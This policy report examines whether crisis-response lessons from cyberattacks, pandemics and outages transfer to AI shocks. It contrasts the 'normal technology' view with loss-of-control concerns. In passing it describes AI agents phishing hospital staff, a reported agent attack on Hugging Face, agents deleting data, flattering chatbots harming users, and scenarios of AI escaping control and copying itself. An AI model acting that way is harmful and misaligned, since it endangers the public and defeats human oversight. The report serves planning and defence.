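# The case that lessons from past crises apply to most AI shocks

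## The view and the argument for it

An AI shock is a sudden event, caused or worsened by artificial intelligence (AI), that disrupts services, money or safety beyond a single organisation. Governments, banks and hospitals already have plans for sudden disruption from other causes, such as cyberattacks, bank failures and power cuts. Specialists in AI policy disagree about how well those plans would work in an AI shock. The answer affects whether money and effort should go into improving existing plans or into separate arrangements for AI.

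An invented but plausible case shows the disagreement. A criminal group uses AI agents (AI systems that work through multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser or a command line) to target the staff of several hundred hospitals. The agents read public profiles, write each employee a convincing email and collect the passwords that some employees hand over. By morning, forty hospitals cannot open their pharmacy or booking systems, and nobody there knows yet that AI was involved.

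Some officials would use their existing plan. Hospitals would cut infected machines off the network, switch to paper, divert ambulances, restore their systems from backups and warn their neighbours, as they would after any similar attack. Other officials would want a new plan, because the attackers moved faster than a human crew could, the agents may still be running and changing their approach as the defenders respond, and no hospital plan settles who can make an AI company shut the agents off.

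Both camps are arguing about playbooks, which are written and rehearsed plans for who detects, decides, contains, restores and informs in a crisis. Officials who would use the existing playbook rely on transfer, meaning they expect a lesson or tool from one kind of crisis to work in another with at most some adaptation. The most widely discussed worldview on their side is the normal technology view.

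### AI as normal technology

In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They regard AI as a powerful tool that people can and should keep under control, and they want societies to govern it much as they governed earlier general-purpose technologies. *AI as Normal Technology* also classes electricity and the internet as normal, so the word does not mean minor.

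The view starts from the claim that technology spreads slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the building of products, adoption by particular firms and diffusion through the economy. The later stages are slow because organisations have to change. Factory owners had electric power for decades before it raised their productivity much, and it did so only after they had rearranged their buildings and workforce around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, though this use came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. They expect still more delay where errors are dangerous. They give the example of a sepsis-prediction tool made by the health-software company Epic, which did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. If they are right, accidents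 with AI should appear sector by sector, under regulators who know the sector.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in control, and they think this is possible without a perfectly behaved model or human approval of every action. Their methods come largely from older engineering: audits, monitoring, automatic cut-outs, and the security rule of "least privilege", under which a program gets only the access its job needs. When part of a task requires superhuman speed, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers automate only that part and keep people in charge of the whole. Narayanan and Kapoor think commercial pressure will mostly push companies to keep AI under control, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth buying, and that regulation will cover the cases where this pressure falls short.

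To counter deliberate misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor favour downstream defences, which are placed where harm would occur rather than in the AI model. They argue that a model asked for a persuasive email cannot tell whether the request comes from a marketing department or a thief. The email becomes part of a crime when the attacker combines it with other harmless-looking steps, and that combination exists only in the attacker's own code. So a model strict enough to block the thief would also block the marketing department. Email filters, browser warnings, operating system restrictions and staff training do not have this problem. For biological weapons, the corresponding points of defence are the purchase of materials and the screening of orders. Narayanan and Kapoor say hardened infrastructure would also protect against misalignment, where an AI system acts against its developer's or user's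 intent.

### Resilience and the no-regret measures

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer resilience to nonproliferation. Nonproliferation means limiting who may have powerful AI, for instance through export controls, licences to build or distribute powerful models, or a ban on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. They think such limits would fail, because the know-how has already spread and the cost of training keeps falling. They also think the limits would do damage while they lasted, because if a handful of firms supply everyone, a flaw in one model exposes every service that runs on it, much as worms in the 2000s exploited the dominance of Microsoft Windows. In the slides of a World Bank talk, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan adds that nonproliferation makes shocks "much more sudden when they do occur". A society that has relied on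 keeping a capability scarce will have built few defences by the time it leaks.

Narayanan and Kapoor take their definition of resilience from the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, who define it in its simplest form as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". Marchant and Stevens consider change in complex systems inevitable. They want a system's core functions to survive, even if it doesn't return to exactly how it was, so that it can "experience shocks while retaining essentially the same function, structure, feedbacks, and therefore identity". A hospital that keeps treating patients while using paper records for a week is resilient in this sense. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that work on resilience has to begin before the harm does, although its purpose is to limit damage afterwards.

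Their use of "shock" is broader than the one above. A sudden jump in what attackers can do, or the theft of a company's model, counts as a shock even if no harm follows. Resilience then covers making harm both less likely and less severe after such a shock.

Narayanan and Kapoor sort proposals for AI resilience into four groups and describe three of them as "no regret", meaning that they help whichever forecast of AI proves right.

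| Group of measures | Examples | No-regret? |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting the foundations of democracy | A free press, equitable labour markets | Yes |
| Building capacity for defence and policymaking | Research on AI risks, transparency duties for developers of high-stakes systems, technical expertise in government, AI literacy | Yes |
| Direct measures that are useful in any future | Early warning systems, defences against identified risks, incentives for defenders to use AI, reporting of adverse events, whistleblower protection | Yes |
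| Measures that suit a world where AI is normal technology | Competition, open model releases, several regulators in place of one | No: they might make a superintelligent AI harder to control |

They would still pursue the measures in the last row, cautiously, and want policymakers ready to change course. The rows above it are more interesting for crisis planning because they include early warning and adverse event reporting, which are crisis tools or close to it. The examples do not include playbooks, exercises or powers agreed in advance. The essay is about how to govern a technology and does not offer a complete theory of emergency response.

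### The argument, and how much of it is theirs

With that addition, the case for relying on past lessons runs as follows.

1. Most realistic AI shocks will be of kinds already seen: outages, frauds, attacks on computer networks, market disruptions.
2. Crisis tools act on effects and on chokepoints (the places harm must pass through in order to spread, such as a payment network or a supplier of synthetic DNA), so they work whatever the cause.
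3. Where AI adds speed or scale, plans need adapting, not replacing.

Hence lessons from past crises transfer to most AI shocks.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not set the argument out in this form. The claim that plans need adapting comes closest to what they say. They expect defences against AI-enabled misuse to look much like existing ones, "adapted and strengthened for AI-enabled attacks", and they say of protections against phishing that "the fundamental approach remains valid". Extending this claim from defences to plans, with their chains of command and phone lists, is a further step. A sympathetic reader writing for O'Reilly, the technology publisher, complains that the essay only touches on the risks of scale, meaning that AI lets people do things in volumes and at speeds never available before. The adaptation claim most needs support on those risks.

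They make only part of the claim about effects and chokepoints. They say that precautions against bioterrorism, such as restricting access to dangerous materials, will also work against bioterrorists who use AI, and the whole case for downstream defence depends on reasoning of this kind. But they have standing protections in mind. An email filter works without anyone having to act, whereas a playbook works only if somebody recognises the event, has the authority to act and can reach the right people. Evidence about filters does not settle whether that will happen.

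Narayanan and Kapoor's one example of a tool for use during a crisis is the circuit breaker, a rule that halts trading when prices fall too far. They mention it in connection with the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge on the American stock markets in which automated trading is widely suspected of playing a part. A trading halt fits the premise very well, since it responds to the price and needs no theory of why the price fell. But they use the case to show that regulators can respond to a new hazard, and the curbs they describe came after the crash. The example therefore supports the idea that a tool can be used without knowing the cause more strongly than the idea that existing tools will be enough.

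The claim that most shocks will be familiar is the part of the argument with the least basis in Narayanan and Kapoor's work. They do say that well-established patterns should hold for AI unless there is specific evidence to the contrary, and they call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. But they present their account as the median outcome and decline to attach probabilities to it, so it gives no figure to support "most", and they leave out military AI. Their later essay *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) also fits poorly with the claim. In it they call the social impact of AI three to five years ahead "anyone's guess". They point out that the harm flattering chatbots did to some users' mental health surprised most observers, while AI manipulation of elections, which many had predicted, had not materialised. They want resilience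 largely because institutions will have to react to things nobody foresaw.

Defenders of transfer can fairly reply that the surprises in the guide are mostly slow social harms, while the premise is about sudden events. They can also read the premise as a claim about effects rather than causes. Forty hospitals losing their pharmacy systems is a familiar emergency, however strange the cause. This reading is sensible, but it makes the argument depend mostly on the premise that crisis tools work whatever the cause. If responders have to find and stop the source before they can contain the damage, familiar effects will not be enough for the plan to work.

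### Attackers do not wait for diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on slow diffusion only for their argument about jobs and growth. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), which is mainly about emergency action by governments, they note that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process by which organisations adopt a technology. Their argument about misuse depends instead on how much society invests in defence and on the offence-defence balance, that is, whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability.

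Schneier made this point before the AI debate, in *How Changing Technology Affects Security*. He observed that a society has to adopt a new security technology as a group, which takes agreement, coordination and sometimes a long procurement process, while an attacker can simply start using it. In the hospital case, slow diffusion therefore makes things worse, because the hospitals adopt slowly and the criminals had their agents working in one night.

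Narayanan and Kapoor instead point to a record of defenders catching up. Programs that search software for flaws have outdone human specialists for years, they write, and anyone could download them. Defenders got more out of these programs than attackers did because they had better access to their own systems. This is real evidence for adaptation over replacement, at least in cybersecurity. But Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that when self-spreading malware was new, the balance between attack and defence was completely upset for a time, and teenagers could bring down major websites. They do not expect the AI transition to be smooth by default, and they name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as under-defended. In their slides, Narayanan is more optimistic about preparedness for catastrophic risks, writing, "We have work to do but we're on track."

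The slow spread of AI, then, supports the case for transfer only for accidents, and perhaps for some market disruptions. For attacks, the case has to depend on the claims about crisis tools and adaptation. One can also accept the normal technology view's economic claims and reject its safety claims. The guide calls that position coherent because the two sets of arguments barely overlap. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) holds roughly this position in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. By Narayanan and Kapoor's account, he agrees with them about the labour market but thinks AI's dangers are abnormal because its capabilities emerge in ways that even its developers do not foresee.

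### Who else makes the case

The closest version of the transfer argument from another source is in the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), a commentary on that summer's attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. The Foundation, an American think tank, compares the attack with the Morris worm of November 1988. The worm was a graduate student's experiment that got out of hand and reached some 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet then. System administrators who mostly did not know one another improvised a defence overnight. Within weeks, Carnegie Mellon University had a Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) to take charge of the next such event. The Foundation wants equivalent teams for incidents with AI agents.

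The lesson that transfers is to build institutions early. Nobody in 1988 had a playbook to reuse, and the Foundation for American Innovation does not say that one exists for agents now. It also acknowledges that progress was slow. CERT began with four part-time workers, some with no background in security, and a working international network took until about 2005. Throughout, lack of trust between teams was a bigger obstacle than technique. The Foundation warns that there will not be the better part of two decades this time, so in effect it recommends the same remedy on a much faster timetable.

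Other writers support parts of the argument. A reviewer in the law journal Jotwell endorses the normal technology view, arguing that AI can be governed through "normal order", though this concerns ordinary law and not emergencies. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, makes resilience and risk management core elements of a national AI strategy. He allows for systems much more advanced than today's, so his case for resilience does not depend on AI staying ordinary. Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, recommends keeping drafted AI agreements ready, as officials do in arms control, finance and trade, because a crisis leaves no time to negotiate from scratch.

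The main opposing view is that AI may become an autonomous, superhuman actor, and that no past crisis resembles a contest with one. According to Prospect, Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, holds that the goals of such systems are unknowable and dangerous. In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), the blogger oliviahelens argues that earlier technologies complemented human thought while AI emulates it, so electricity is the wrong comparison.

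Some evidence on this side concerns response plans. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, describes two tabletop exercises that it ran in April and June 2025. The scenario was loss of control at a leading AI laboratory, meaning that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop it. The institute concluded that existing monitoring and response lagged well behind what current and near-future models could do. Two exercises on a scenario the institute chose cannot show how likely such an event is, and a gap at an AI laboratory is weak evidence about plans at a hospital or a bank. The exercises do suggest that, for this kind of shock, there may be no adequate existing plan that could be adapted.

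The disagreement over policy is narrower than the disagreement over AI. oliviahelens rejects almost every step of the 2025 essay but grants that its conclusions about resilience and decentralisation could still hold. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this becomes more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves. They add that if they are wrong, they will probably be completely wrong.

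## Why a response plan can fit a crisis it was not written for

The case for relying on past lessons depends most on its second premise, that crisis tools work whatever the cause because they act on effects and chokepoints. Emergency planners used a version of this idea for decades before AI shocks became a concern. It holds better for some parts of a plan than for others.

### The parts of a playbook

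Much of the vocabulary of computer-incident playbooks comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency. NIST first published its *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* in 2004. The 2012 edition set out a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident review. In a 2025 revision, NIST dropped the cycle and made incident response part of everyday cyber risk management, partly because recovery from a serious incident now often takes weeks or months.

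A slightly finer division is more useful here: prepare, detect, decide, contain, restore, learn. In the invented case of the forty hospitals, preparing means keeping backups offline, printing paper forms and listing whom to call at night. Staff detect the attack when they realise that the pharmacy system's failure is more than an ordinary crash. Someone with authority then decides to cut the network, knowing this will also stop systems that still work. Technicians contain the damage by disconnecting infected machines and cancelling stolen passwords, then restore systems from clean backups in the order that patients need them. Some weeks later, managers meet to learn from the event and change the plan.

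Preparing for a crisis, restoring services and learning from what happened depend little on the cause. Paper forms, for example, work as well after a flood as after a cyberattack. Detecting and containing a crisis depend on the cause much more, because staff have to recognise a particular sign and then interrupt the way the harm is happening. Disconnecting machines helps against a network intruder, but it does nothing when a hospital's doctors have followed bad advice from a faulty AI diagnostic tool. In that case, the hospital has to withdraw the tool and trace the patients. Deciding what to do depends partly on the cause, since the chain of command stays the same but the person in charge has to understand the problem well enough to choose a response.

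### Planning by function

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates disaster response in the United States, uses an approach called all-hazards planning in its *Comprehensive Preparedness Guide 101*, the manual that American states and towns use to write emergency plans. The approach is based on the observation that emergencies have very different causes but share many effects. A flood, a wildfire and a chemical spill can each force officials to order an evacuation and open shelters, so a town needs only one good evacuation plan for all three.

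A plan in FEMA's usual format has a basic part that sets out who is in charge, followed by annexes for functions such as public warning, shelter, medical care and keeping government running. Separate annexes cover what a particular hazard requires, such as decontamination after a chemical spill.

All-hazards planners put cause-specific material in an annex to the general plan. For AI, the useful question is how long that annex has to be. For hospitals attacked through AI agents, it might take a few pages to explain how to reach the company whose model the agents run on, what to ask of it, which records to keep, and how to tell whether the agents are still active. For an AI system that its own developer cannot stop, the annex could easily be longer than the general plan.

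FEMA also published guidance on cyber incidents in 2023, covering the roles of state and local emergency managers. *Handling Pandemic-Scale Cyber Threats*, by the security specialists Shostack and Dykstra (2024), found no American plan, in government or industry, for a very large cyber event. It describes the FEMA guidance as perhaps the closest thing the United States has to planning for the wider consequences of one.

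### Institutions, procedures and technical fixes

Procedures, technical fixes, and institutions with assigned roles can all carry over from one crisis to the next. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 involved all three. WannaCry was ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to release them. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), reports that it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service (NHS) £92 million.

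An independent researcher stopped the spread that evening by buying a domain name. Each copy of the program tried to contact that address and shut itself down if it got an answer. The fix was cheap and worked worldwide, but it was useless against any program that did not make the same check. Similarly, Britain's stock of influenza antivirals did nothing against the coronavirus in 2020. A technical fix depends on facts about one cause, so it rarely works against another.

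A procedure written for one crisis can keep working in later ones until a new crisis breaks one of its assumptions. Shostack and Dykstra give the example of airport screening. Pandemic planners assumed that people who could pass on a disease would have symptoms such as a fever or cough, so checking travellers would slow its arrival. The procedure was sound for the diseases they had in mind, but COVID-19 spread from people with no symptoms, so staff could carry out the checks perfectly and still miss infectious travellers.

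Institutions carry over best to new crises because the people in them can notice that a procedure has stopped working and change it. The bodies that responded to WannaCry and the financial crisis of 2007–08 had no plan written for those events. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had only recently opened when WannaCry struck, but it could still coordinate the response, which Chatham House attributes to its technical credibility. In the financial crisis, governments worked mostly through central banks, finance ministries and the G20 group of large economies, and they turned the existing Financial Stability Forum into the Financial Stability Board.

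That advantage is limited by an agency's mandate. The lead role of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency covers the computer systems of civilian federal departments, and Shostack and Dykstra consider it unclear whether the agency would lead if somebody found a dangerous flaw in every smartphone or router. A capable body can also act too late. During WannaCry, some NHS trusts, which run English hospitals, shut down their own systems as a precaution because central advice had not reached them in time.

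### Britain's influenza plan

Britain's experience of COVID-19 was the hardest recent test of whether a response plan can fit a different crisis, because the country had planned for an influenza pandemic. In its first report, on resilience and preparedness, published in July 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and was written for influenza. The Inquiry judged it outdated and too inflexible to adapt, and found that ministers and officials had virtually abandoned it when COVID-19 arrived.

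The Inquiry objected to more than the choice of virus. The planners had assumed that infection would be widespread and concentrated on coping with the sick and the dead, giving too little thought to preventing spread. Britain therefore entered 2020 without a system for testing, contact tracing and isolation that it could quickly expand. The Inquiry also described the institutions responsible for emergency planning as labyrinthine, and criticised the failure to act on past exercises, including Exercise Cygnus, a 2016 influenza rehearsal.

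Defenders of transfer can argue that this counts only against plans built on a single scenario. A planner who followed the all-hazards method would have listed the functions that any dangerous infection might require, such as testing and tracing, and prepared each for a range of diseases. The Inquiry's own recommendations fit this argument. It asked for risk assessments that cover a wider range of scenarios, a single strategy for the whole UK, a national pandemic exercise at least every three years and an independent statutory body for preparedness. South Korea's experience also gives the argument some support. The country overhauled its testing and tracing after a 2015 outbreak of MERS, a different coronavirus disease, and used both early in 2020.

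This defence is partly right, but it excuses the British planners' confidence too easily. In the 2011 strategy, officials assured readers that their plans could be adapted to another infectious disease, such as SARS, but they had not done the adapting. The plans' reliance on a single scenario is easy to see in hindsight, but it was not apparent from outside beforehand. The Global Health Security Index, an international ranking of preparedness, placed Britain second in the world in 2019.

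COVID-19 and influenza cause similar crises. Both are respiratory infections that fill hospitals and empty workplaces. The influenza plan failed against COVID-19 because the two diseases differ in whether public health teams can usefully interrupt the spread. Influenza passes between people so fast that tracing contacts achieves little once it is widespread, while the coronavirus at first spread slowly enough for tracing to help. Likewise, an old plan may fail against an AI shock that looks familiar in almost every respect if the plan is wrong about how to contain it, and may succeed against a very strange one if its containment step happens to work.

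### Comparisons with the financial crisis, WannaCry and COVID-19

Wilkinson and colleagues instead ask when a crisis leads to lasting international rules, because they think only a crisis will break the deadlock over rules for AI. They chose the financial crisis, WannaCry and COVID-19 for their variety, and describe the responses as interventionist, networked and improvised.

The response to the financial crisis has been credited to four conditions that held at once. All the major economies suffered similar harm, suitable institutions already existed, experts understood how the trouble spread, and a few officials had the authority to act quickly. The WannaCry cyberattack met similar conditions inside Britain, where the government went on to centralise its handling of cyber crises. It led to little lasting change internationally because no institution had jurisdiction. COVID-19 was widespread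 and urgent, but governments lacked both a shared understanding of the crisis and a strong enough institution to manage it. The World Health Organization could declare an emergency but could not enforce anything, and governments quarrelled over where the virus came from and competed for vaccines.

Chatham House concludes that responses work best when they build on existing bodies, expertise and monitoring, which supports the claim that institutions carry over from one crisis to another. For AI, it recommends relying more on scenario exercises and existing networks of experts, and giving the government institutes that test AI models a formal role in crisis response. But it also wants devices that "do not yet exist at scale", such as automatic circuit breakers inside AI models. Stock exchanges already use circuit breakers to halt trading, but those in AI models would have to recognise a dangerous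 answer, such as one that solves the main problem holding back someone trying to make a biological weapon, and that difficult task is new.

Chatham House does not present its comparison as a full audit of the three crises, and it acknowledges that people still dispute how successful the financial response was. Three cases chosen to differ can also suggest conditions for success but cannot test them, especially when the conditions come from those same cases. And a crisis can produce good rules after a bad response, or bad rules after a good one, so the comparison gives only indirect evidence about whether a playbook would work during a crisis.

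One of the four conditions bears directly on AI shocks. In 2008, bankers and regulators could agree on how the panic was spreading. In the hospital case, nobody knows on the first morning that AI is involved, and if the AI company and the victims later disagree about whether it was, the response could end up more like the one to COVID-19 than the one to WannaCry. Chatham House expects narrow technical crises in a single sector to be easier to coordinate than broad disruption, which would make past lessons more likely to apply to most of the shocks expected under the normal technology view.

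Shostack and Dykstra study the response itself. They ask what COVID-19 can teach about a cyber event so large that every member of a big group would have to change how they live or work for a month or more. An event could also qualify by breaking an assumption that everybody relies on, as the failure of a major encryption method would. They draw six lessons, largely from a 2023 book by the Covid Crisis Group, a self-appointed team of American experts:

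- Responders need trustworthy statistics, and the systems that produce them take years to build.
- Informal networks of experts are extremely valuable.
- Unclear roles slow everything down.
- Communication has to be clear, and the channels themselves may fail.
- Existing plans may not tell anyone what to do.
- Social and economic weaknesses make the damage worse.

The lessons on this list carried over from medicine to computing because they concern people and organisations rather than viruses, which fits the pattern above. The lesson about existing plans, however, is that they can fail to transfer. America had pandemic playbooks before 2020, but the Covid Crisis Group complained that the main one "did not actually diagram any plays". Shostack and Dykstra expect the same trouble with cyber plans, and they doubt that companies' playbooks could be scaled up into a national one. General lessons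 can thus carry over even where finished plans do not, and people who say that "lessons transfer" sometimes mean the lessons and sometimes the plans.

Shostack and Dykstra admit that their analogy between cyber events and pandemics has limits. Computers have some advantages over bodies, since large software makers already send out repairs routinely and a wiped machine can usually have its software reinstalled. After an Iranian attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco, 30,000 machines needed reinstalling. But a digital threat can reach everywhere almost at once, and may not allow the three months of warning that COVID-19 gave. They consider only the United States, decline to estimate how likely such an event is, and say that no cyber event has yet matched COVID-19. They wrote before AI agents became capable attackers, and agents would reduce the warning time further.

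### China's four phases

Chinese officials have gone further than most in applying an old emergency framework to AI. The Emergency Response Law sets out four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for warning signs, limiting harm and rescuing people, and helping those affected recover and rebuild. Authorities have used this sequence for natural disasters, severe accidents and outbreaks of disease. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) traces how they extended it to AI.

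China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 listed AI security among the areas for mass monitoring and prevention, beside earthquakes and infectious diseases, but did not add AI as a new type of emergency. In Chinascope's translation, the types are natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies and social security incidents. The last type includes crime, terrorism and financial crises. This is close to FEMA's logic, since officials monitor AI as a possible cause and classify the emergencies it produces under the existing types.

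In September 2025 TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, adopted an emergency guide for generative AI services. According to LexisNexis, the legal information company, the committee took its method of classifying incidents from a 2023 national standard and its detailed preparation measures from a 2017 one, neither of which was written for generative AI. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, the guide's last phase is "review and improvement", whereas the general law's is recovery and reconstruction. A chatbot incident usually leaves less to rebuild than an earthquake does, and the new wording is closer to NIST's final phase.

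Zhang and colleagues want the same framework to cover far worse events, such as an AI system that helps somebody build a weapon of mass destruction or escapes its developer's control. For the first two phases, they propose frontier safety policies, in which an AI developer commits in advance to adopt specific safeguards once a model crosses a set threshold of dangerous capability. The table lists the main measures they suggest for each phase. The division into familiar and new measures is this report's own, based on what an ordinary computer-security team would already recognise.

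| Phase | Familiar measures | Measures new to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Sharing information on threats; a direct channel to government | Safeguards tied to thresholds of dangerous capability |
| Monitoring and early warning | Watching for suspicious use | Testing models for dangerous capabilities; watching data centres for AI systems that copy themselves |
| Response and rescue | Repairing flaws; reporting incidents | Cutting off a model's users, or the computing power it runs on |
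| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigations without blame; rehearsals based on past incidents | Revising the developer's safety policy |

The monitoring phase changes most and the last phase least, much as one would expect from the playbook cycle. Zhang and colleagues concede that frontier safety policies mainly help with dangers that developers can anticipate and measure, and that the later phases need other tools. They also note that Chinese rules so far deal mostly with harmful content and ordinary security, and seldom with catastrophe.

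Adopting a guide shows only that officials found the old framework usable on paper. The closest thing to a test came in early 2026, when the open-source AI agent OpenClaw spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments. China's national computer emergency team, which was set up to deal with network attacks, warned that the agent could misinterpret its user's instructions and delete emails or essential production data. Regulators restricted its use in state-owned firms and government agencies. This fits the argument for transfer, since an existing institution took on a new kind of hazard. But it acted before any disaster, so it did not have to contain one.

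A May 2026 policy gave companies more responsibility for containment. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reports that it requires developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by their agents. Ordinary emergency plans include the same steps. But fire services and health agencies can usually go to the emergency themselves, while a government facing a runaway agent may depend on the developer to act.

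The warning phase raises a different doubt. Zhang and colleagues compare tests for dangerous capabilities with earthquake monitoring, but a seismic network detects a quake that has already begun and gives people at most a short time to take cover. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, Chinese regulators described a harder case in the 2025 edition of their AI safety framework, in which an AI system's intelligence leaps suddenly and unexpectedly, after which it might gather resources and copy itself. If that happened between two rounds of tests, the response would have to begin without a warning phase.

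## Outages and cyberattacks

Outages and cyberattacks are the AI shocks that most resemble crises responders already know. If existing plans fail for these shocks, they are unlikely to work for less familiar ones. The outage that the American security company CrowdStrike caused on 19 July 2024 is a good starting point because it involved neither an attacker nor AI. Imagining that an AI model had caused it instead shows which parts of the response depended on the cause.

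### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches Windows computers for signs of intrusion. It runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. Shortly after 04:00 UTC, the company sent its customers a routine file describing new attack methods. The file made Falcon read a 21st item from a list that held only 20, and Windows crashed. The machines restarted, loaded the same file and crashed again.

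CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft later estimated that it had disabled 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many of the disabled machines belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters. Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet loaded it, but those that had crashed could not start up to download a correction. Technicians had to start these machines in a restricted mode and delete the file, often by hand. If the disk was encrypted, they also needed a recovery key, and some firms kept their keys on servers that had crashed too. Ten days later, CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of the Windows machines running its software were back online.

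Nobody was in charge of the overall response. CrowdStrike published repair instructions, and Microsoft sent out engineers and released a recovery tool. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) passed on guidance and warned about fraudsters posing as technical support, while the British government convened COBR, its emergency committee. Customers' own staff did most of the work, so the results varied a lot. Delta Air Lines was still cancelling flights several days later, when other American airlines hit by the same crash were flying normally.

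### If the faulty update were an AI model

Suppose several thousand firms and public bodies use one AI model, which runs on its developer's servers, to answer customers, write software and sort hospital referrals. The developer withdraws the model at an hour's notice after finding a dangerous flaw. Or suppose the developer instead releases an update that makes the model send a small share of referrals to the wrong clinic.

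Much of the preparation would be the same as for any outage. The organisations that coped best would have a list of the services that depend on the model, a manual procedure for the urgent ones and staff who remember how to follow it. The list can be hard to draw up because suppliers may build a model into their products without customers noticing. CISA faced a similar problem in October 2026 with PHP, a programming language behind up to 70% of websites. According to ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed*, the agency told organisations to search their systems for PHP because the language is often hidden inside other software.

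A spare model is also a less reliable backup than a spare server, because the server runs the same program, while a different model may respond differently to the same instructions. A hospital would need to test the spare model on real referrals before a crisis, and keep testing it as both models changed.

If the developer withdrew the model, people would notice within minutes, as they did in 2024. A faulty update would be much harder to detect. The model would go on writing fluent letters, and the first sign of trouble might be a patient whose appointment never came. To catch the fault sooner, somebody would have to compare samples of the model's work with what happened to the patients, which computer-security teams don't normally do.

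Deciding whether to keep a withdrawn AI model offline could also be harder. In 2024, CrowdStrike could withdraw its file without consulting anyone because no customer wanted to keep it. If a developer withdrew a model because it was dangerous, hospitals that relied on it could have safety reasons of their own for wanting it back. The CrowdStrike response doesn't show how to resolve that dispute.

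Containment might be easier than in 2024. The developer could restore the previous version of the model on its own servers, which would fix it for every customer at once without a technician visiting any machine. This would not work for open-weight models running on customers' own computers, and it would not correct letters the model had already sent or faulty code it had written. The hospital would have to find and check every referral the model had handled since the update. Hospitals already trace patients this way when a manufacturer recalls a faulty implant, so the useful lesson would come from medical safety staff rather than the IT department.

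Restoring services would be quick if the developer could bring back the old version. If not, thousands of customers might switch to two or three rival models on the same morning and overload them. The final review would also be less conclusive than CrowdStrike's. CrowdStrike's engineers could trace the crash to a missing item in a list, but an AI developer often cannot trace a bad answer to one place in a model. The developer might only be able to retrain the model, test it again and watch it more closely.

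Specialists think plans for this kind of event still need to be developed. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, who ranked coordinated response frameworks and playbooks for AI security incidents third among the most cost-effective priorities. The paper is mostly about attacks, and some of its authors work for companies that sell AI security services, a conflict of interest they disclose. Its view is close to the third premise, that plans need adapting, but it does not treat the adaptation as minor. It recommends playbooks that reflect how AI products pass through chains of suppliers, and it argues that older security practices alone cannot fully deal with the new threats.

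### The outages and breaches of autumn 2026

In October and November 2026, responders had several chances to act during incidents in which the public suspected AI. The first began on 21 October, when PHP's developers released fixes for two flaws that let an attacker run commands on a web server without a password. A researcher had found one of them with an OpenAI model, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws*. *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) reports that governments and companies around the world took websites offline that day.

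On 29 October, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. The next day, The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) reported that there was no evidence of AI in the theft. But according to Binance's initial report of 3 November, described in Khaleej Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview to compromise computer before $6.3-billion attack* (2026), the attackers used a fake job interview to get into an employee's computer, then used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over two colleagues' machines. By this account, AI was involved only as a company tool that the thieves misused. The rest of their method was not new. The FBI blames a North Korean group, but North Korea denies this.

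Binance followed the usual sequence. It suspended deposits and withdrawals, rebuilt or replaced the affected systems and reopened withdrawals in phases, starting with the assets customers most wanted. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) reports that Binance froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion in assets. Binance also promised to repay customers. Standard containment steps had been less effective in June, when Binance's security team found malicious software on a wallet engineer's computer, replaced the machine and changed his credentials. The attackers had already learned the engineer's role and who his colleagues were, and they came back through another employee in September.

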